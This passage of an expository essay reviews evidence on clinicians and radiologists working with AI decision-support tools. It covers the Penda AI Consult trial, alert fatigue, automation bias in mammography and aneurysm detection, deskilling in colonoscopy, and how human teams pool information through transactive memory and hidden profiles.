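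The notes improved much more clearly. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of the panel judging a diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds for a treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the researchers found no clear improvement in the specific decisions they examined, such as prescribing malaria drugs, prescribing antibiotics for fever, or diagnosing high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons were small, with only 315 patients in the one on fever, so a real improvement could have gone undetected.

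The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases and mostly so in 42.4%, or about 92% in total. It judged only 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

Many of these 716 unjustified decisions came from clinicians who acted on part of an alert but left out something the panel thought they should have done. Clinicians ignored only 232 alerts. Even if the panel objected every time clinicians ignored an alert or followed it fully, it must also have objected to at least 289 of the 573 partial responses. The true number is probably higher, since the panel had little reason to object when clinicians fully followed good advice.

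Advice can also be safe and appropriate but not very useful. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR that she finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time, though they are seldom wrong. In one case, she thought a four-month-old boy just had a cold, but his high heart rate triggered a yellow alert to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

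### Why good flags may not change outcomes

One explanation for the trial's result is that clinicians did not always act on the tool's flags. Unlike Penda's earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. But even if clinicians had acted on every flag, the trial might not have shown a difference, because treatment failure was rare.

The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Even that could be too few if most errors do no immediate harm. Suppose a treatment error doubles a patient's risk of treatment failure, the overall failure rate is 2%, and AI Consult reduces treatment errors from 57% of visits to 49%, as in the 2025 study. Failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.9%. A trial would need roughly 350,000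 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this, and more after allowing for similarities between patients of the same clinician.

A correct diagnosis also has to lead to treatment. Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians with the tool classified 1,447 patients as at risk of diabetes, but only 74 (5.1%) had a diabetes test. Of the 132 patients these clinicians newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 23 started treatment. Testing and treatment rates were similarly low without the tool. Untreated diabetes or high blood pressure would also rarely cause a treatment failure within 14 days.

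Some of the outcomes may have made good care look worse. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those whose medicines were all appropriate. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients are more satisfied when they get the medicine they expected. If AI Consult leads a clinician not to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic, the patient may be more likely to come back with the same cough, and that visit could count as a treatment failure in the trial.

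### False alarms and alert fatigue

People tend to respond less to alarms that are often false. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton varied the share of alarms that were true while students worked on another task. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate the alarms were true, so they answered about half when half were true.

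This habit leads people to miss real problems when they can't tell which alarms are true. In the earlier example of an AI that checks 1,000 items, 18 of its 67 flags (27%) were right. A user who opened 27% of the flags at random would find only about 5 of the 18 problems.

Professionals don't always behave like this. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens et al., 2009) analysed 495 warnings that aircraft might come too close together. Of these, 45% were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore true ones and no slower to respond. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the warning sounded. They could see the aircraft on their screens and judge the danger for themselves, which probably protected them from the effect found in the students. A radiologist can usually judge a flagged spot in the same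 way, but a clinician will find it harder to check a warning about a disease she knows little about.

Too many alerts can be a problem even when they are accurate. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, studied electronic reminders in primary care. Each additional reminder in a visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood that clinicians would accept one. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. The study was observational, so part of the drop could be because visits with many reminders were more complicated.

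Penda encountered both problems while developing AI Consult. In early tests, acknowledging one red alert could set off another check before the clinician had finished typing, producing a series of pop-ups that made no clinical sense. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts too often. Korom and colleagues say these alerts were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too drastic a change in how clinicians took notes. After Penda changed the tool, some clinicians still complained of alert fatigue. One said it kept marking injections red even after the clinician had noted that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

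A system can raise many false alarms and still miss many real cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an evaluation of software that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

### Following a wrong suggestion

People can also trust a flag too much and act on it when it is wrong, which researchers call a commission error. The best-known radiology experiment on this is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Sánchez describes how 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct grade.

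| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group chose the correct grade less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment didn't test the radiologists without suggestions, so the drop combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of correct ones. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of real products.

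A newer experiment used a commercial product and did compare it with unaided reading. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists examine 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Each radiologist read every scan with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans contained at least one false flag. The researchers recorded how often the radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm at a place the AI had wrongly flagged:

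| Radiologists' experience | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderate | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| High | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

With the AI, the least experienced radiologists also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of these 30 false findings, compared with 9 without it. But they benefited most from the correct flags, finding every real aneurysm with the AI and only 69% without it. The other two groups found nearly all of them unaided. A hospital that discouraged its trainees from following flags would reduce their false findings, but it could also lose much of this benefit.

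The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong flags much better in this experiment than in the one on mammograms. One reason may be that an aneurysm flag marks a place on the scan that an expert can inspect, while a grade for a whole mammogram is harder to check. Sánchez offers a similar explanation, as an untested hypothesis, for why AI has helped more with finding abnormalities in images than with open-ended diagnosis. With only three radiologists in each group, the difference between the experiments could also be due to chance.

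A patient may be sent for an unnecessary follow-up even when the radiologist recognises that a flag is false. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel obliged to recommend a follow-up for a flag they thought was wrong, because of the legal risk if it turned out to be right.

Training people to use AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who received language-model advice with errors deliberately added reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. There was no untrained group, so we can't tell from the trial whether the course helped. In another experiment, wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

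The evidence from real patients on the button version of AI Consult is easy to misread. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), reviewers examined 1,469 visits and judged the AI's advice potentially harmful in 115. The harmful advice appeared in the final notes for 67 of those visits (58%). First drafts of the notes contained a risk to the patient in 547 visits, and clinicians reduced or removed that risk after consulting the AI in only 118 of them (22%). The researchers conclude that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice than helpful advice.

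However, a later audit of the cases that reviewers had rated most serious found that most involved omissions. For example, the AI sometimes endorsed a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who kept that treatment would seem to have followed harmful advice, although she had only stuck to her own plan. At least part of the gap between 58% and 22% may therefore reflect clinicians' reluctance to change their minds, which would lead them to keep their own mistakes whether the AI endorsed them or objected.

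### Setting the threshold

Most flagging systems estimate how likely a problem is and raise a flag when the estimate passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more problems but produces more false flags.

The best threshold depends on what each outcome is worth. If catching a problem brings a benefit *B* and checking a false flag costs *C*, a flag is worth raising when the chance of a problem exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*). If the benefit is 50 times the cost, that is about 2%. This favours a low threshold when a missed problem could be fatal, and the radiologists in the aneurysm study agreed that finding aneurysms mattered far more than avoiding false flags. The number of false flags can be very large, though. Kim and colleagues consider an AI with 91.2% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity, used on patients of whom 2% have an aneurysm. Only about one flag in ten would be right. (They give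 one in nine, apparently because they divided the true flags by the false ones instead of by all flags.)

The formula assumes that people respond to flags the same way at every threshold. In the earlier example, a low threshold produced 18 true flags and 49 false ones, and a high threshold produced 12 true flags and about 5 false ones. If people open the same share of flags at both thresholds, they find more problems at the low one. But if the share they open matches the share that is usually right, as it did for most of the students in the alarm experiment, they will find about 5 problems at the low threshold and 8 or 9 at the high one. People find more problems at the low threshold only if the share of flags they open there is more than two-thirds of the share they would open at the high one.

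This calculation counts every problem equally, including those the person would have found anyway. The six problems the AI no longer flags at the higher threshold are the ones for which it has the weakest evidence. If people also find that evidence weak, they are more likely to have missed these problems, so raising the threshold may remove the most useful flags first.

AI Consult interrupts clinicians only for red alerts and leaves yellow ones for them to open, so it doesn't depend on a single threshold. Penda set the boundary between the colours by giving the model examples. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, for instance, but an incomplete history usually doesn't. Limiting the interruptions protects clinicians from constant pop-ups, but it also lets them ignore a yellow alert like the one that led Njeri to the infant's heart defect.

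User feedback tends to raise the alert threshold. Korom and colleagues say that clinicians notice immediately when alerts appear too often, and Penda adjusted the tool partly in response to their complaints. Clinicians are much less likely to complain about a missing alert, because they usually don't know it should have appeared. To check whether the threshold is now too high, Penda needs doctors to review visits that ended with a green tick, as they did in the 2025 study.

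## What happens to human attention when the AI raises no flag?

If an AI examines a scan and flags nothing, the person reading the same scan may search it less carefully or be quicker to dismiss something odd she notices. She can then miss a problem she would have found without the AI, a mistake researchers call an omission error.

### An eye-tracking study of mammogram readers

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the UK's NHS breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader examined 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later, they examined the same 60 with an AI product made by Lunit, which marks suspicious areas and scores them from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something on 14 of the 20 mammograms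 without cancer.

Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, a typical reader found ten without the AI but only five or six with it, as median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also fixated slightly less often on these mammograms when they had the AI. Their eyes paused on a spot 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

On the 14 cancer-free mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. It seems odd that false flags would make readers better at recognising healthy women, but the scores may explain it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, with two marks scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers picked out something suspicious on it without the AI, and only two did with it. The product displayed every mark that scored at least 10, so readers may have taken a low score as a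 sign that the spot was probably harmless. Their fixations on these mammograms were also a little shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. (AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract attributes them to the false flags.)

With the AI, readers recalled fewer women whose cancers it missed and fewer healthy women whose mammograms it falsely marked. They might have become more reluctant to recall anyone on the second reading. The study can't rule this out, because every reader worked unaided first and no comparison group read the mammograms twice without the AI.

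The AI was also wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, far more often than in ordinary screening. Readers who noticed this may have trusted it less than they would a product they used every day, in which case the study understates the problem. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience with AI and that the researchers tested only one company's product.

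The 32-point drop applies only to cancers that the AI misses. In the South Korean study, a commercial product missed 14% of invasive breast cancers. If readers lost 32 points of sensitivity on that 14%, they would miss between four and five more cancers in every hundred. To offset that loss, the AI would have to flag as many cancers that readers would otherwise have missed.

### Searching less, or dropping a suspicion

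The readers' eye movements changed much less than their results. When the AI missed cancers, the readers made about one fewer fixation every half-minute but found almost half as many of those cancers. They probably looked at many of the cancers they missed and either failed to recognise them or decided they were harmless.

A Swedish study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), gives some support to the second possibility. Three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Two read each mammogram separately, and two of the three discussed any that either reader had found suspicious. They did this first without AI and then, after a six-week gap, with a Lunit product.

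| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, of 379 | 307 (81%) | 284 (75%) |
| Healthy women recalled, of 379 | 124 (33%) | 53 (14%) |

With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it, and found 16 they had missed without it. In their separate readings, they changed their answer from suspicious to normal 168 times. In 161 of these cases, they had originally rated the mammogram 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, and they seldom changed their minds about anything they had rated 4 or 5. This suggests that the AI's low scores led them to drop weak suspicions. They were usually right to do so, but in 54 of the 161 cases the woman had cancer.

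The radiologists' unaided readings were unusual, though. When other radiologists had read the same mammograms in ordinary screening, they recalled only 2% of the healthy women and found 61% of the cancers. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women. The AI's makers had designed it for ordinary screening, and the researchers had set it to match a typical screening radiologist. Using it brought the study radiologists' recall rate part of the way back down.

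Readers can also search less and do better. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but they spent 5.4 seconds on the area of the cancer instead of 4.4. Their accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The researchers call this a more efficient search. That holds when the AI marks the right place, but a cancer it misses is in the part of the breast that now gets less attention.

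### Earlier experiments on omission errors

People made omission errors with much simpler machines. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. For half of them, an automated aid announced when a gauge or the map needed a response.

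The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed only 0.18. The students with the aid didn't watch the gauges closely enough, even though they knew the aid was fallible. The experimenters had warned them that it could miss events and told them that the gauges were always right. The students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

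The students with the aid did better overall, however. They responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others, because the aid helped them on the many events it announced correctly. (The report also says they caught 65% of the six unannounced events, but 2.44 misses means 59%, which is the figure that fits their total score.)

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports omission errors in a task closer to reading scans. The researchers asked 42 students to look for scratches, cracked parts and bad soldering in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Some students worked alone. The others believed that a robot had already inspected the boards and marked the defects, though the researchers had added the marks. The researchers blurred each picture except for a small square that followed the mouse, so they could record where each student looked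 and for how long.

The robot marked defects perfectly in the first 240 pictures but missed five in the last 80. Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five, compared with 3.30 for students working after the robot. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each picture, took about the same time, and gave similar ratings of their effort and sense of responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students in the robot group kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. They connect this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone.

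The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only five unmarked defects and about 20 students in each group. But if the result holds more generally, a hospital couldn't check whether its radiologists had become less vigilant by measuring how long they spend on unflagged scans.

Here too, the students and the robot together did better overall than the students working alone, who found about 80% of all defects. The robot marked 91 of the 96, so students who kept its marks and found 3.3 of the other five would have reached about 98%.

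### Is "AI omission trust" a new idea?

Karraz and Shahin's untested proposal, AI omission trust, describes this same reliance on the absence of a flag. They argue that the more a clinician trusts a system to detect problems, the more reassured they are when it raises no flag, and that time pressure adds to the temptation to stop searching. If they are right, a long run of good flags makes clinicians more likely to overlook a problem the system misses.

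Much of Karraz and Shahin's idea predates their paper. Meyer had already distinguished acting on an alert from relying on its absence, and Skitka's experiment had measured what happens when people rely on an aid that fails to alert them to something. Alberdi (2009) had outlined how people who work with computer aids come to make omission errors, using cancer detection as the main example. Karraz and Shahin say their idea differs from automation bias because automation bias occurs when a recommendation is present, but Skitka's report defines automation bias to include omission errors as well as errors from following bad advice.

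They mainly add the claim that the reassurance a clinician takes from silence doesn't depend on what she knows about the miss rate. This claim is worth testing because some reliance on silence is reasonable. In the earlier example of an AI with 90% sensitivity, the absence of a flag lowered the chance of a problem from 2% to about 0.2%, so a radiologist who ignored this would waste a lot of effort. She would show AI omission trust only if silence reassured her just as much when she knew that the AI missed half of all problems. An experiment could give groups of readers the same flags but tell each group a different miss rate, then compare how hard they search the unflagged scans.

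Karraz and Shahin also argue that requiring clinicians to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's output can't prevent this kind of error, because there is no recommendation to judge when the AI is silent. In their example, a radiologist must record her assessment before she views a flag, but nothing triggers this requirement when the AI finds nothing. However, if the requirement applied only to flagged scans, she would know from being asked for an assessment that the scan had been flagged. To hide the AI's result, the rule would have to apply to every scan.

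### How much vigilance can people afford to lose?

An AI can make people miss some problems and still help them find more in total. The net effect depends on how many problems only the person finds (*b*), how many only the AI finds (*c*), and how the AI changes the person's search.

Without the AI, she catches the *b* problems and those that both would find. Suppose that with the AI she accepts every correct flag. She keeps the shared catches and gains *c*. But the AI is silent on the *b* problems, and she may now miss some of them. If she still catches a fraction *r*, she loses (1 − *r*)*b*. The AI therefore raises the number of problems she catches when

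*c* > (1 − *r*)*b*.

She breaks even when *r* = 1 − *c*/*b*. If the AI detects more problems than she does (*c* > *b*), it helps even if *r* is zero, because she could do better by copying its flags.

In the Stockholm study of head scans, the first radiologist found 43 bleeds that the product AI-B missed, and AI-B found 3 that the radiologist missed. AI-B would help only if *r* were above 1 − 3/43, or 0.93. AI-C found 17 bleeds that the radiologist missed and missed 10 that the radiologist found, so it would help at any value of *r*.

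None of the Stockholm radiologists worked with these products, so *r* has to come from other experiments. For the mammogram readers, *r* is 39/71, or 0.55. The table shows what share of the 176 bleeds the first radiologist would catch with each product, compared with 86% when working alone.

| Source of *r* | *r* | With AI-B | With AI-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss of vigilance | 1.00 | 88% | 96% |
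| Circuit boards | 0.78 | 83% | 95% |
| Simulated flight | 0.61 | 79% | 94% |
| Mammograms | 0.55 | 77% | 93% |

Any of the three measured losses would make AI-B harmful, even though it would bring a small gain if the radiologist's vigilance didn't change. For AI-C, the choice of *r* matters little.

The percentages are illustrative because they apply a loss from one task to another. Readers would probably rely less on AI-B than these figures assume, since it raised 94 false flags and people tend to trust the absence of a flag less when an aid's flags are often wrong. The calculation also weights every bleed equally and leaves out the time people spend on false flags.

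Assuming that people accept every correct flag is also unrealistic. If the radiologist accepts only a fraction *s* of the flags on problems she would have missed, the AI's contribution shrinks from *c* to *sc*. With *r* at 0.55, she would lose between four and five bleeds by using AI-C, so she would have to accept at least five of its 17 useful flags to catch more bleeds with it than without it.

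The Swedish mammograms allow a rough test of the rule, because the same radiologists read them with and without AI. With AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed without it but missed 39 they had found, so the AI reduced their total by 23. We can also estimate *r*. The software alone found 261 cancers, 46 fewer than the unaided radiologists, so *b* must be 46 more than *c*. If the AI flagged all 16 of the newly found cancers, *c* was at least 16. It can't have been more than 72, the number of cancers the radiologists missed without AI, so *b* was between 62 and 118. If the AI flagged none of the 39 newly missed cancers, *r* was between 0.37 and 0.67, a range that includes the 0.55 from the eye-tracking study.

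This estimate is probably somewhat low. Radiologists who read the same mammograms twice change some of their answers even without AI, so not all 39 losses were due to the software.

### Does skill fade?

The value of *r* describes what people miss while using an AI. They might also become worse at finding problems without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths called adenomas, some of which turn into cancer. Sánchez reports a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after clinics began using it routinely. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

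A drop of that size would matter to patients, but the study only compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them, such as which patients came in. Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research, not as proof that AI causes people to lose skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

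| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they used the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear change between the first and last periods, so these doctors had neither lost skill nor kept the benefit. The experienced doctors' results barely changed.

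The trial doesn't settle whether doctors lost skill. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall Budzyń and colleagues reported. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

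AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies. With so few doctors, differences in talent could easily explain the gap.

### Searching before seeing the AI's marks

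The most obvious remedy is to have people finish their own search before they see the AI's marks. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with students who had no medical background. The students looked for cancers pasted into real mammograms, and red boxes served as the simulated aid's marks. They missed fewer cancers overall when the boxes appeared only after they had searched the image than when the boxes appeared with the image, and they raised no more false alarms.

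Letting people choose whether to look at the marks worked less well. In another of Kunar's experiments, students could see the boxes after searching but did so in only 34% of trials.

Searching first doesn't fully remove the problem, because people still know the AI will check the image afterwards. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people's first search covered less of an image when they expected an aid's marks to follow than when they had no aid. A reader can also find a cancer in her first search and then dismiss it when the AI doesn't mark it, as the Swedish radiologists may have done with their weak suspicions.

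A hospital could prevent that by letting the AI add findings to the first reading but never remove them. But it would then lose the benefit seen in the Swedish study, where radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women with the AI. They could not have done so if they had been required to keep every suspicion from the first reading.

Any loss of skill would weaken this remedy too, since it depends on how well people search without help.

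### Telling people what the AI misses

Warnings have had mixed results. In a second experiment in Skitka's report, 144 students worked on the simulated flight alone or in pairs. The experimenters told some of them about omission errors and how to avoid these by watching the gauges. These students followed fewer of the aid's six wrong instructions than students with ordinary training did, an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84. But they were no better at noticing events that the aid had failed to announce. Adding a second crew member didn't reduce omission errors, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction. The prompt appeared only when the aid announced something, so its failure isn't surprising.

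Kunar and Watson (2023) had more success in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*. Telling people about the aid's drawbacks before they searched mammograms made no difference at first, but a stronger warning with firmer instructions reduced their over-reliance, and it also worked when cancers were rarer. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the marks on the image with a written message about whether the image might contain a cancer, and found that changing the message's wording affected how well people detected cancers.

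All these were general warnings that the aid could be wrong. A radiologist who hears only that her software misses some cancers has to search every unflagged mammogram harder, which is difficult to keep up for a whole day. If she knew that it often missed architectural distortion, or tumours outside the usual area of the breast, she could concentrate on those. Showing her examples of cancers it had missed might help more than a written list, because she would learn what to look for. None of these experiments tried either approach.

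An AI could also indicate which of its negative results are doubtful. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?*, describes a system, presented at a radiology conference, that shows how reliable its own reading of each mammogram is. Its use was associated with 93% sensitivity, and 94.6% of negative results were correct. More than 5% of the negative results were wrong, so the test must have included far more cancers than ordinary screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer. These accuracy figures don't show whether radiologists search harder when the AI marks its reading as unreliable.

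Taib and colleagues recommend setting thresholds so that the AI misses fewer cancers, since their readers often dismissed false marks. But they warn against adding marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds on mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds on those with four or more. Lowering the threshold adds marks, so meeting both aims would require a more accurate AI.

What a hospital tells its radiologists about the AI's misses can also go out of date. In an editorial on the eye-tracking study, the radiologist Paola Clauser points out that even experienced readers may not notice when an update to the AI or the mammography machine changes the AI's performance. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of its own cases.

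Radiologists can collect some of this information themselves. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises them to form their own reading before opening the AI's output, and to write one line whenever they and the AI disagree. Once follow-up showed who was right, this record would give estimates of *b* (problems only the radiologist found) and *c* (problems only the AI found). It would omit problems that both missed, but the break-even rule doesn't need those. The rule does need *r*, which the record can't supply, because a radiologist who searches less carefully when she expects the AI to check her work won't know what she would otherwise have found.

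## How do human teams pool what different members notice?

A radiologist who writes down each disagreement with an AI learns what each of them is better at finding. Colleagues learn this about each other without keeping records. People in a radiology department know who reads children's scans best, and who is more likely to dismiss something that should be checked again. Psychologists have studied this kind of knowledge since the 1980s, along with the ways teams fail to use what their members know.

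### Knowing who knows what

*The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) summarises the psychologist Daniel Wegner's idea of transactive memory, in which each member of a group remembers some things and remembers whom to ask about the rest. The group can then draw on far more than any one member knows, as long as its members are roughly right about who knows what.

Liang, Moreland and Argote tested the idea in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (1995). They taught people to assemble a radio, some in groups of three and others alone. A week later, everyone assembled a radio in a group of three. Those who had trained together kept the same partners, and the others got new ones. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. Videotapes suggested that transactive memory explained most of their advantage.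 Members of these groups remembered different parts of the job, trusted each other's knowledge and worked together smoothly.

Kyle Lewis turned these three signs into a questionnaire in *Measuring Transactive Memory Systems in the Field* (2003). Specialisation is how much members differ in the knowledge they hold that the team needs. Credibility is how much they trust each other's knowledge, and coordination is how smoothly they combine it. The questionnaire records what members believe, so a team could score well on credibility because everyone trusts a colleague who is often wrong.

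Transactive memory lets team members know different things, but they also need shared mental models, which are similar expectations about the task, the roles and the procedure. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of trauma teams, whose specialists can coordinate quickly because each knows what the others are about to do.

In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010), DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 65 studies of the knowledge that team members have in common and the knowledge they divide among themselves. Teams with more of either tended to perform better, and the link was stronger for divided knowledge. Much of this evidence is correlational, so members of some teams may have come to trust each other's expertise because their team was already doing well.

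### The hidden profile

A team can know who its experts are and still not learn what they know. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates this with three people choosing between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally persuasive. Everyone knows all four facts for B, but only one of the facts for A.

| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Favours |
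|---|---|---|---|
| First member | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Second member | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Third member | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| All facts pooled | a1 to a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | A, by 7 to 4 |

Researchers call this a hidden profile. If the members voted at the start, they would all choose the wrong option, and they can discover the mistake only by sharing information that counts against that option.

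In Stasser and Titus's experiment, students in groups of four chose between three candidates for student president. In one version, each student saw only two of the best candidate's eight good points but all four of his bad ones. They also saw all four of a rival's good points but only one of his four bad ones. Together, the members of each group had the complete profiles, but groups tended to choose whichever candidate most members had favoured at the start. Tests of what the students remembered suggested that discussion had reinforced their one-sided impressions of the candidates.

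*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 such studies. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two correlations from this meta-analysis. The share of the available unshared facts that a group mentioned correlated at 0.56 with the quality of its decision, while the share of the discussion it spent on unshared facts correlated at only 0.25. Mentioning more of the unshared facts seems to matter more than spending longer discussing them.

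### Why people mention unshared facts less and believe them less

Part of the explanation, as Stasser and Titus point out, is that the more people know a fact, the more likely someone is to mention it. If each member in the example has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to only one member has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all three has a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. On average, the group will hear about 2.5 facts for A and 2.6 for B, so the discussion will lean slightly towards B even though nobody has argued unfairly. If the probability is 50% instead, the averages become 3.9 for A and 3.5 for B, and the discussion leans towards A, the right choice.

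People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which makes the imbalance worse. Financial incentives don't seem to fix this. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) paid people for choosing the best option and gave each fact an explicit score, so that nobody could disagree about its value. Groups still found the best option less often than they would have by guessing.

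Even when someone mentions an unshared fact, it influences the group less than a shared one. The other members can't confirm it, so it lacks what researchers call social validation. Listeners also judge facts by whether they fit their own preference. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation by Faulmüller and colleagues that almost half of groups would fail to solve a hidden profile for this reason alone, even if their members exchanged everything they knew. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues also cite, people rated a partner more favourably when the partner mentioned facts that agreed with them.

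Some remedies work better than others. Making a group accountable to an outside audience improved neither the exchange of facts nor the decision. Assigning each member a candidate to argue for brought out more unshared facts but didn't improve decisions, whereas real disagreement within the group improved both. Telling members who knew about what also improved both, and in effect gives a new team a ready-made transactive memory. Nicholson and colleagues had some success by asking groups to imagine that their decision had failed and to explain why.

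Delaying opinions also helps. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups found the best option when members exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they began with preferences. When an AI outlines a suspicious region on a scan, it gives people a fact to inspect, whereas a "low risk" label for the whole scan is more like a preference. The experiment did not involve AI, but it suggests that people might make better use of the outline if they saw it before the label.

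Familiarity also helps. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked three-person groups to identify the suspect in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When members held different clues, groups of three acquaintances and groups of two acquaintances and a stranger did best. The last result is mildly encouraging for a department that adds an AI, since a newcomer doesn't necessarily stop acquaintances from pooling what they know.

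### Does a flag meet the same discount?

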